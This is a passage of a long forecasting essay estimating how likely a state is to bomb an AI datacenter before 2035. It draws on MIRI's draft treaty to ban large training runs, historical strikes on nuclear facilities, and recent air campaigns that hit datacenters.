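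Some critics accused Yudkowsky of encouraging violence by individuals, which he has repeatedly rejected. The accusation returned in April 2026, when someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, condemning violence and intimidation of any kind. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that force used to enforce a ban differs from violence by individuals because people can foresee it and avoid it. For example, a government that knows the rule can keep its datacenters legal.

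Yudkowsky also argues that private attacks would not achieve their goal. If one company closed, others would buy its share of the chips, and if one researcher stopped work, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. In his view, only a worldwide ban could work, and states would have to impose it.

### From an essay to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the full argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft treaty to accompany it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress and others had been asking what legislation would help. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team released a much fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis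 and colleagues, 2025).

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit would be below what companies had already used. People could keep using existing models.

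Members would also have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not practically train a banned model. The draft would restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods, because it would let people do more with the chips they had.

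To catch cheats, members would compare chip sales records with declared stocks, look for heat and power lines in satellite images, interview technicians and protect whistleblowers. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think a datacenter with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

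A member accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, demand that the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force against any offender, inside or outside the agreement, but they could skip these steps in an emergency. The forcible measures include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. Whoever used them would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop.

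A strike would be easier than this sequence suggests, because a single member could attack without the Council's permission and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government's datacenter could become a target even if the government only wanted a better commercial chatbot.

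### What would have to happen before 2035?

An enforcement strike would clearly satisfy the strict reading, because its whole purpose would be to hit the datacenter. But five things have to happen in order, starting with the ban.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement to limit AI training. The channel that Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up in May is a modest beginning. Scher and colleagues sketch a route to adopting such an agreement in which the two governments would first jointly renounce certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on power grids, and start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels and give advance notice of large training runs before negotiating limits. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and an AI agreement that took that long from now would miss the deadline.

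MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will for a policy often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is possible, and AI is advancing fast enough to cause such a crisis. But a ban signed in 2034 would leave very little time for a country to defy it, resist pressure to comply and have a datacenter bombed before 2035.

For the ban to lead to an airstrike, a country with enough computing power would then have to hold out. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so members could cut off a holdout's supply, though not completely. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Yudkowsky's examples of possible holdouts are Russia and North Korea, but the countries most eager to defy Washington generally have few chips. Russia has struggled to replace the servers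 it lost in October, and North Korea would have to steal its chips. The Gulf states are building very large datacenters, but they rely on American companies to do it. Like most countries with many chips, other than the United States and China, they have a lot to lose by defying Washington.

A member could also leave, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. If that member were China or the United States, deciding whether to attack would be as dangerous as under MAIM.

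Detection should be the easiest condition to meet at first, but it would get harder if algorithms kept improving. Historically, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips when the ban begins would need about 1,200 after four years and fewer than 50 after seven. Scher and colleagues become unsure how easy detection would be at around 1,200 chips. The research restrictions are meant to prevent these algorithmic improvements. If they failed, the holdout might not need a datacenter.

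Whether peaceful pressure works depends partly on how early it starts. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and finish a run a thousand times larger than the limit in just under four months. Sanctions rarely work that quickly. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after several rounds of sanctions, and North Korea kept its bombs despite them. But a large datacenter takes a long time to build, and members who spotted the construction could apply pressure well before any training began.

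Finally, a government has to order the airstrike. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Security Council imposed sanctions and nobody attacked. Yudkowsky thinks the ban's members should bomb a North Korean datacenter if diplomacy failed, even though the country has roughly 50 warheads, and he doubts it would use them to retaliate. Governments that had given up advanced AI out of fear of it would probably be bolder than they were in 2006. They might still prefer a cyberattack, which would not count as an airstrike here.

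The table multiplies two sets of guesses. Each percentage assumes that everything in the rows above it has already happened.

| Condition | Sceptical | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China bring a ban into force in time | 5% | 20% |
| A country with enough chips defies it | 30% | 50% |
| Members find out | 80% | 90% |
| Pressure short of force fails | 30% | 50% |
| A member bombs the datacenter before 2035 | 30% | 50% |
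| All five | About 0.1% | About 2% |

Even if a ban were certain to come into force in time, the same guesses would give only about 2% and 11%.

### Why a credible threat might never be carried out

Yudkowsky wants the threat to be so clear that nobody tests it. Suppose a country outside the ban values a working datacenter at 10 and would lose 20 if the ban's members destroyed it. Building is worthwhile only if the country thinks the chance of a strike is below one in three. If it is sure the members will attack, it doesn't build, so there is no strike. If the members would never attack, it builds and no strike follows. A strike is most likely when the country underestimates the members' resolve, for example by putting the chance at 10% when they are determined to attack.

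Yudkowsky says he uses such blunt language partly because polite warnings can be misread. He cites the view that Hitler misread Britain's politely worded warnings before invading Poland in 1939, and that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake over Kuwait in 1990. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that agreements like theirs often leave the threat of force implicit, but they state it explicitly because they think clarity makes deterrence work better.

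Some governments would be hard to deter even if the threat were clear. If the holdout in the example valued the datacenter at 200 because it expected superintelligence to make it rich and safe, it would build unless it thought the chance of a strike was above about 91%. The draft keeps military action available partly for governments like this one, which see superintelligence as a prize and don't share the members' fear of it.

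A ban could also make other strikes less likely. If the United States and China had both stopped developing advanced AI and could check on each other, neither would have much reason to bomb the other's datacenters out of fear of falling behind. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, had argued in his MIRI essay on MAIM that governments should draw their red lines earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in datacenters, so that they can see a breach in time to respond.

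If the United States and China signed a ban, the forecast should therefore rise only a little, if at all. It should rise much more if a country with tens of thousands of advanced chips then refused to join and kept building.

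## How often do states bomb countries they are not already fighting?

Forecasters can check guesses like those about an AI ban against history. No state has started a fight by bombing a datacenter, so they have to use the base rate of attacks on other targets. States have occasionally sent aircraft or missiles to destroy one important site, such as a reactor or a factory, in a country they were not fighting at the time. The rate of these attacks is relevant to the strict reading, because destroying the site is the purpose of the operation. States also start air campaigns against one another, and two recent campaigns came to include strikes on datacenters. The rate at which such campaigns start is relevant to the new-war reading.

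### Strikes on a single site

Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several atomic bombs. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of such attacks, reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

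Israel's raid on Osirak is the usual precedent for a peacetime strike, yet Israel and Iraq were formally at war. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973 and had never signed even an armistice. Excluding the raid for that reason seems too strict, because the two armies had not fought for almost eight years, which looks like what the Red Cross calls a general close of military operations. King's exclusion also concerns conflicts in which lots of things are targeted, and Israel was bombing nothing else in Iraq. If Osirak had been a datacenter, he would probably have counted the raid. He would not have counted Iran's attack on the same reactor eight months earlier, because Iraq had invaded Iran days before and the Iranian jets hit the reactor on their way home from another bombing raid.

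In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet running. This example is a little weaker than Osirak because Israel had occupied Syria's Golan Heights since 1967, and lawyers generally treat an occupation as part of a continuing conflict. Otherwise it is a very clear example, since Israel hit one building and stopped, and Syria bulldozed the ruins instead of retaliating.

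The less famous American strike on Sudan in August 1998 fits the strict reading best. Cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The American government said the factory was making an ingredient of nerve gas, on evidence that many people later doubted. The United States was not fighting Sudan before or after the strike. Al-Shifa also resembles a datacenter more than any reactor does, because it was a commercial building in a city and the attacker claimed that it secretly served an enemy as well as its ordinary customers.

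The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 are harder to classify. Israel began them on 13 June, after exchanging missile strikes with Iran twice in 2024. It gave the nuclear programme as its main reason, but it also bombed missile launchers, air defences and commanders. Georgia Tech's article on the attack adds that Israel openly killed several nuclear scientists while bombing the infrastructure, a combination it calls atypical. King's reply about air defences suggests that a campaign like this could count if datacenters took the place of the nuclear sites. The United States bombed three nuclear sites and nothing else, but it joined on the tenth day of Israel's war, so a strict reader would probably say that the conflict already existed.

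Several other attacks belong on the list, though most of them are doubtful.

| Strike | What was hit | Already fighting? | Was the site the purpose? | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Osirak reactor | Formally at war, but no fighting since 1973 | Yes | Probably |
| United States on Iraq, January 1993 | Zaafaraniyah uranium enrichment plant | Yes, after the 1991 war | Yes | No |
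| United States on Sudan, August 1998 | Al-Shifa factory | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, December 1998 | Many sites, apparently only one of them relevant to the nuclear programme | Yes | No | No |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Al-Kibar reactor | Formally at war, with an occupation | Yes | Probably |
| Probably Israel on Sudan, October 2012 | Yarmouk arms factory in Khartoum | Not openly | Yes | Doubtful |
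| United States, Britain and France on Syria, April 2018 | Three chemical weapons sites | The United States had struck Syrian forces a year earlier | Yes | Doubtful |
| Iran or Yemen's Houthis on Saudi Arabia, September 2019 | Two oil facilities | Saudi Arabia was at war with the Houthis | Yes | Doubtful |
| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | Nuclear sites, missiles and commanders | Had exchanged strikes in 2024 | Largely | Doubtful |
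| United States on Iran, June 2025 | Three nuclear sites | Joined Israel's war | Yes | Probably not |

The table includes only attacks on facilities that matter for what they make or do. It leaves out raids on headquarters, air bases and individuals, and it may miss some attacks from before 1980. It also leaves out three small drone attacks in Iran that people have attributed to Israel: on a centrifuge company near Karaj in 2021, the Parchin military complex in 2022 and a military site in Isfahan in 2023. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes these as part of a covert campaign that also included assassinations and sabotage. If Israel's intelligence service flew the drones, its armed forces did not carry out the attacks. People would argue at length in King's comments about whether a similar attack on a datacenter counted as a military airstrike.

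The base rate depends on how many of the doubtful cases one admits and on when one starts counting.

| Cases counted | Number | Per year since 1946 | Per year since 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shifa only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Also Osirak and al-Kibar | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Also the four doubtful cases | 7 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Counting from 1980 slightly overstates the rate, because the first case came just after. Counting from 1946 probably understates it, because for decades few air forces could hit one distant building without sending a large fleet of bombers. The middle row gives the most reasonable estimate, 0.04 to 0.06 strikes a year, or one every 16 to 27 years, within a full range of 0.01 to 0.15. This rate covers all strategic sites worldwide, so datacenters could account for only part of it.

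Scholars who count only attacks on nuclear programmes get similar numbers. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar, or about 0.03 a year. Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, counts four, or about 0.05 a year, by adding the December 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2003 invasion. A strict count would exclude both, because American and British aircraft had been patrolling Iraq's skies for years by 1998, and the 2003 invasion was not an operation against a building.

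### What predicts an attack?

A single rate for all pairs of countries hides differences between them, which the record of attacks on nuclear programmes shows. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. An attack counts if a state authorised the force and intended to delay the other's acquisition of a nuclear bomb. A state seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official approved one that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

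They later extended the list of attacks to 2007, which brought the total to 16. Fourteen of these took place during a war or in its aftermath. For example, the Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

Previous violent conflict between the two states was among the strongest predictors. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated its effect in their statistical model at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same figures. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't show whether the result would hold in a different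 model.

Their explanation is that a state with a violent history with a rival expects the rival to use the bomb in their next conflict. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war against each other. The target's form of government also matters. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, considered building a bomb or built one.

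In the 2009 version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. States accepted severe consequences if they thought a rival's nuclear weapons would seriously threaten them. This finding could support the view that states will bomb AI datacenters, since it suggests that their fear of the technology would outweigh their fear of the response.

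But the study looked at attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so its result may not apply to China or the United States. The finding also fits poorly with the histories of individual decisions. India's leaders dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because they feared condemnation. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked George W. Bush to bomb al-Kibar, and Bush declined because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. With only 16 attacks to study, fear of the consequences can decide several cases without showing up as a statistical pattern.

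In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran. They judged an attack on its nuclear sites to be less likely than the press was suggesting, because Israel and Iran had no history of open war and Iran had spread its programme over many sites. Israel and the United States attacked thirteen years later. Israel and Iran had exchanged fire in 2024, so the attack fit the theory better than it fit the forecast. Similarly, two countries that look safe in 2026 because they have no violent history could develop one well before 2035.

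### Strikes that governments considered and dropped

Governments consider such attacks much more often than they carry them out. Fuhrmann's survey describes about ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear sites but didn't. An older thesis, Herbst's *Preventive strikes on Nuclear facilities*, puts the number considered since the Second World War at "perhaps ten". If we add the two peacetime strikes to Fuhrmann's cases, governments carried out about one in six of the attacks they seriously considered, or three in thirteen if we also include Israel's 2025 attack on Iran. The true share is probably lower, because some discussions must have stayed secret, while airstrikes rarely do.

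John F. Kennedy was very worried about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. His government considered hitting the Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. Planning continued under Lyndon Johnson, but the United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American and Chinese troops had fought each other in Korea only a decade earlier, and China was highly authoritarian, so both of Fuhrmann and Kreps's main predictors of an attack were present. Fuhrmann attributes the decision not to attack partly to the expected military consequences.

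The Soviet Union seriously considered the same attack in 1969, which is probably the best historical comparison for a strike between today's AI powers. Soviet and Chinese soldiers had killed each other on the border that March, the governments detested each other, and the Soviet Union was far stronger. But China already had a small nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union didn't attack. One case can't prove that the arsenal was the reason. Still, outside a war, no state has ever made a preventive airstrike on the nuclear sites of a country that already had the bomb, although American officials discussed one against the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Horschig also considers such strikes unlikely because of the risk of war between nuclear powers.

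In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea. International inspectors had found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants, and the country had announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defence secretary, later said he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". A deal called the Agreed Framework ended the crisis for a time, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb twelve years later.

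Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States in the 1970s to help attack a South African nuclear plant, and Libya looked for partners to raid Israel's reactor after the strike on Osirak, but neither got help.

Bélanger explains why the United States rarely carries out such attacks by looking at arguments inside the government. Officials who oppose a strike cite the other state's past restraint as evidence that it can be deterred later. If they persuade their colleagues, an attack becomes much less likely. This would help explain why allies are safe but a hostile government with a reckless reputation is not. It also means that a rival's behaviour in unrelated disputes could affect how Washington responds to that rival's datacenters.

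If credible news reports said that a president or prime minister had approved plans to bomb a rival's AI datacenters, the chance of an attack would be roughly one in five or six, judging by the nuclear record, and much lower if the target had nuclear weapons. The CNAS report on China is a think tank's proposal for an exercise, which falls well short of serious consideration in this sense.

Many attackers also have quieter options than airstrikes. Horschig counts 70 known operations against nuclear programmes from 1940 to 2023, including cyberattacks, sabotage and killings. Very few were peacetime airstrikes like Osirak. The early 2020s already had 15 operations, more than the whole of the 1980s, and Horschig sees a slight upward trend. This trend is weak evidence about airstrikes, because the count includes hacking that was barely possible in the 1980s, and Israel is suspected of many of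 the recent operations. But it does suggest that states have become more willing to attack each other's technology in ways that stop short of war.

### How often do new air campaigns begin?

The standard datasets on war are not much help with this question. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the most widely used, records an armed conflict only when fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. The strike on Osirak, which killed 11, falls below that threshold. The Correlates of War project requires 1,000 battle deaths for a war. Both thresholds exclude many short campaigns. The project's separate list of militarised disputes is far too broad, because it includes threats and shows of force.

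Micah Zenko, then at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), counted 36 limited uses of force by the United States in about twenty years, or 1.8 a year. CFR summarises his book in *Discrete U.S. Military Operations Have Been Ineffective*. That rate is far higher than any plausible rate of new conflicts because many of the operations targeted armed groups, such as the drone strikes on al-Qaeda in Pakistan, or took place in countries where American forces were already active.

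The Dartmouth's *Zenko analyzes military strategy* (2011) reports that 16 of the limited US strikes Zenko studied succeeded militarily, six had mixed results, five were inconclusive and nine failed. The strikes met less than 6% of their political objectives. The United States kept ordering them for two decades despite this record, so a low chance of success deters states less than it might seem. Analysts often argue that bombing a datacenter would achieve too little to be worth it, and they may be right, but a state could still decide to do it.

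For new campaigns between states, counting by hand works better. The table below lists cases since January 2022 in which one state bombed another from the air and the attacker either hit the other state's own forces or facilities, or came under fire in return. It includes only cases where the two states had not been exchanging fire just beforehand.

| Began | Campaign | Length | Datacenter struck? |
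|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia and Ukraine | Continuing | By Russia within four months, by Ukraine after more than four and a half years |
| January 2024 | Iran and Pakistan | Three days | None known |
| April 2024 | Iran and Israel | Under a week, with another exchange in October | None known |
| May 2025 | India and Pakistan | Four days | None known |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, against Iran | Twelve days | None known |
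| July 2025 | Thailand and Cambodia | Five days | None known |
| October 2025 | Pakistan and Afghanistan | Under two weeks at first | None known |
| January 2026 | United States against Venezuela | One night | None known |
| February 2026 | United States and Israel against Iran | Resumed after a ceasefire | By Iran on the second day, by the United States and Israel on the twelfth |

That makes nine campaigns in just under five years, or about 1.8 a year. The list leaves out attacks on armed groups, such as the American bombing of the Houthis and Israel's raid on Hamas officials in Qatar in September 2025. It also leaves out border fighting in which artillery did most of the damage, such as the September 2022 clashes between Azerbaijan and Armenia and between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Including the Qatar raid and the two border conflicts would raise the rate to about 2.4 a year. Counting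 only campaigns that lasted more than a week without a pause would lower it to less than one a year.

A similar count for 2012 to 2021 gives about five campaigns, or 0.5 a year: Israel against Syria from 2013, the United States against Syria in 2017, India and Pakistan in 2019, Turkey against Syria in 2020, and Azerbaijan against Armenia in 2020. The rate over the last five years was more than three times as high, and it isn't clear whether this is a lasting change or a bad few years. A forecaster who gave both periods some weight would expect about one new campaign a year, within a range of 0.5 to 2.4.

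Two of the nine recent campaigns (22%) included a datacenter strike. None of the five earlier campaigns is known to have included one, so the share over the whole fifteen years is 14%. The rate of such campaigns was 0.4 a year over the recent period of almost five years, and 0.13 a year over all fifteen. These rates are very uncertain because they are based on only two campaigns, a count consistent with a true rate since 2022 of anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.3 a year.

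The two campaigns that hit datacenters were also by far the longest. Length probably matters, because an air force that keeps bombing works through its military targets and starts looking for others. But Iran and Russia each hit a datacenter early, in wars they treated as vital. India and Pakistan stopped after four days, and the American raid on Venezuela had a purpose unrelated to servers. The seriousness of a war may therefore predict a datacenter strike as well as its length does, but two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

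The share could well rise. When Thailand and Cambodia fought in July 2025, few military planners had much experience of what a datacenter strike could do. By October 2026, they had seen strikes damage or shut down datacenters in the Gulf, Kyiv and Russia. None of the nine campaigns began after March 2026, so we have no record yet of how states behave in a new war after seeing those strikes.

### How well do these precedents fit datacenters?

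A reactor is a much better target for a single raid than a datacenter is. The nuclear programmes of Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one facility, so Israel could set either back by destroying one building. Datacenters are numerous and mostly commercial, and others elsewhere can partly replace one that is destroyed. In this respect, the nuclear base rate is probably too high for datacenters.

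The difference is one of degree, though. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 even though it was spread over many sites, some underground. Because of that spread, the fighting lasted twelve days instead of ending after one raid. A state that wanted to cripple a rival's AI programme would also have to bomb several places, so its attack would look more like the June 2025 campaign than the single raid on Osirak. Such a campaign could still count under the strict reading if the datacenters were the reason for it.

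Fuhrmann and Kreps observe that a strike sometimes also scared off the foreign companies and governments that a nuclear programme relied on, as when France declined to help Iraq's programme after Osirak. A datacenter in a country that struggles to import chips has a similar dependence on foreign suppliers, unlike one in the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

It is also easier to tell what a reactor is for than what a rival is doing in a datacenter. A hidden reactor with North Korean engineers, such as the one at al-Kibar, has few innocent explanations, and world leaders barely criticised Israel for bombing it. But the United States bombed al-Shifa despite doubts about what the factory was for, and Israel bombed Osirak even though the reactor was officially civilian and under international safeguards.

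The biggest difference between nuclear sites and datacenters may be how leaders see them. Begin spoke of another Holocaust if Iraq got the bomb, and the nuclear record suggests that states attack when they believe they face a threat of that kind. No head of government has publicly described a rival's datacenter in such terms. An estimate based on the nuclear record therefore overstates the danger to datacenters, though it would become more accurate if leaders came to fear AI as much as they fear nuclear weapons.

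Other differences make a strike on a datacenter more likely than one on a nuclear site. RUSI's *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* lists five reasons states use or threaten force against nuclear sites: to stop a weapons programme, to cut off energy, to contaminate ground, to coerce or deter, and because the site lies in the path of a wider operation. Burning servers don't make a region uninhabitable, so states have one less reason to attack a datacenter, but they also lack a strong reason to hesitate. Datacenters are mostly above ground and undefended, and their number is growing, so states have more chances to strike one than they ever had to strike a secret reactor.

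None of the seven clear or doubtful strikes in the middle and bottom rows of the count hit a datacenter. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the share of future strikes that will, adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record. It gives (0 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 11%. Multiplying this share by 0.04 to 0.06 strikes a year gives about 0.005 strikes a year on datacenters, or one every two centuries. The whole range of counts gives 0.001 to 0.017 a year. The rule is crude, and it doesn't account for how datacenters barely existed as strategic targets for most of the period. Someone who thinks AI will become the main object of rivalry between states by 2030 should use a larger share than 11%.

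Air campaigns are a closer match for the new-war reading. In a long war, a datacenter is one possible target among refineries, power stations and telephone exchanges, and an attacker can choose it without holding any theory about superintelligence. The rate of 0.13 to 0.4 a year therefore needs less adjustment, though it is uncertain whether recent violence will continue and whether attackers have learned from 2026. The rate also includes strikes whose intent is disputed, but Iran's war would still qualify without them because of Sharif.

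The fourteen campaigns are much weaker evidence for the strict reading. States began them over territory, missiles, nuclear programmes, militants or, in Venezuela, one man. Only the June 2025 attack on Iran was mainly an attempt to destroy a strategic technology, and Israel had publicly threatened for more than a decade to stop that technology by force.

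## What holds states back?

Governments have decided against most of the attacks on nuclear sites that they seriously considered, often because they feared the consequences. A government considering bombing a datacenter in peacetime would have similar fears about retaliation, the target's allies, anger from third parties and opposition at home. It could usually do some of the damage by quieter means, and in most cases the bombing would also break international law. The strikes of 2026 weakened several of these barriers, but mostly for states that were already at war.

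### Retaliation

The threat of retaliation deters a strike if the attacker expects to lose more from the response than it would gain from the strike. That threat is greatest where the most advanced computing is. The United States has 45% of the world's more than 12,000 datacenters, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the law blog Opinio Juris. The biggest sites for training AI are concentrated even more heavily in the United States and China. Either country would be more likely to retaliate with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones, and an attacker would find a conventional threat easier to believe.

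Nuclear weapons don't prevent every conventional attack. India and Pakistan both have them and still bombed each other for four days in May 2025. Ukrainian drones hit at least five datacenters in Russia in October 2026, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. But the Ukrainian case is weak evidence about peacetime. Ukraine had been fighting off a full-scale invasion for more than four years and had already accepted the risk of attacking targets deep inside Russia. Hitting datacenters added little to that risk, whereas a country at peace with Russia would be taking on all of it.

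The threat of conventional retaliation also deters less during a war, because each side is already doing much of the damage it can. Ukraine hit Yandex partly to show Russia that it could respond in kind, but Russia kept striking Ukrainian datacenters. In October, Russia's Defence Ministry reported six strikes on five datacenters, according to Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026). In early December the ministry reported another, on a regional datacenter in Dnipro, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Sputnik is Russian state media and the ministry may be exaggerating, but neither is presenting Russia as deterred.

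Russia did this even though it seems to have more to lose. Ukraine moved its critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russian policy and Western sanctions have kept Russia's inside the country, as kaarlo (2026) explains in *Data centre warfare*, written for the Digital Economic Security Lab, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford.

Nothing in 2026 suggested that an attack on a datacenter in the United States or China would meet a weaker response than before. American-owned datacenters abroad now look much less safe, since Iran repeatedly attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf. But the United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody knows how it would respond to a single strike on an American company's servers in a country at peace.

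### Allies

An alliance deters an attack by threatening to bring a stronger country into the war. NATO's treaty treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on them all, though each member decides what help to give. The Emirates and Bahrain have no equally firm guarantee from the United States, but they have close military ties with it, and Iran attacked them anyway. American protection was a poor deterrent by then because the United States had already entered the war and could no longer offer to stay out if Iran left the Gulf alone, though it could still bomb Iran harder.

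Guarantees can also fail when an attack is small or might be an accident. In September 2025 around twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and the Polish government asked its allies for consultations instead of invoking their promise of mutual defence. A drone that hit a Polish datacenter could lead to a similar argument about whether Russia meant to.

Ukrainian companies are nevertheless counting on NATO to protect their servers. They have been moving them to western Ukraine and the European Union so quickly that some Kyiv datacenters are now empty, according to a Ukrainian report cited by the Russian newspaper Vzglyad. People in the industry expected Ukrainian companies to have as much capacity abroad as at home by the end of 2026. Russia isn't known to have bombed any of the foreign sites.

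The move puts the host countries at risk. If servers in Poland help Ukraine fight, Russia has a new reason to attack a Polish datacenter. Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reportedly created a similar risk for the Netherlands by storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers there, according to Just Security's March analysis of the Amazon strikes. An enemy that wanted to destroy those recordings would have had to bomb a NATO member. NATO officials already regard datacenters as potential targets, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?*, a Czech summary of a Politico report.

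Events in 2026 weakened this barrier for states that host American companies without a firm American security guarantee, but there is little sign that they weakened it for NATO members.

### Bystanders

A datacenter's customers may live anywhere, so bombing one can anger governments outside the dispute. The strikes on Yandex affected airport websites and glucose monitors as well as the taxi and payment apps. kaarlo found that public bodies and companies in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova seem to use Yandex for email and for DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Ukraine carried out the strikes even though it is on good terms with Moldova.

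This barrier works only if the attacker needs the goodwill of the people it harms. Iran was trying to hurt the Gulf states, so disruption there was part of its aim. Ukraine depends on foreign support, but most of Yandex's users are in Russia, and the company has been losing ground nearly everywhere else since 2022. A strike on a large American cloud site, by contrast, could cut off companies in the attacker's own country and in its trading partners. China would have particular reason to care about this because it exports so much.

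Better backups could slowly lower the barrier to a strike. If Amazon's customers all kept a spare copy in another region, bombing the datacenters in one region would do them less harm, and their governments would have less reason to object. But the attacker would also achieve less, which is probably the larger effect.

### Politics at home

Leaders have to defend a strike to colleagues, legislators and, in a democracy, voters, and a preventive strike on a datacenter would be hard to defend. Even if it worked, people would see the retaliation but not the danger the strike had averted. Most voters would also struggle to understand why a building full of computers was worth a war.

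But domestic politics restrains long wars better than short raids. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives an American president 60 days to get approval from Congress, and an air raid can be over in a night. In the first two months of 2026, President Trump attacked both Venezuela and Iran without first getting that approval. On the third day of the Iran war, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained of "stupid rules of engagement", which Moffet and Travers take as a sign that the United States will be less careful about civilian sites. Domestic politics therefore does less than it used to do to stop an American president from attacking a much weaker country. A raid on China would be different, because Congress and the public could not assume that the fighting would end with the raid.

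Politics can also push a leader towards a strike. Bill Clinton ordered the attack on the al-Shifa factory three days after admitting to an affair, and critics accused him of trying to distract the public. Voters may also want revenge after an enemy attack. In May 2026 Volodymyr Zelenskyy promised an "immediate and tangible" response if Russia returned to full-scale warfare, and in June he announced a 40-day operation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way*. If saboteurs badly damaged a datacenter in a country at peace, that country's government might feel similar pressure to retaliate with an airstrike.

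### Quieter means

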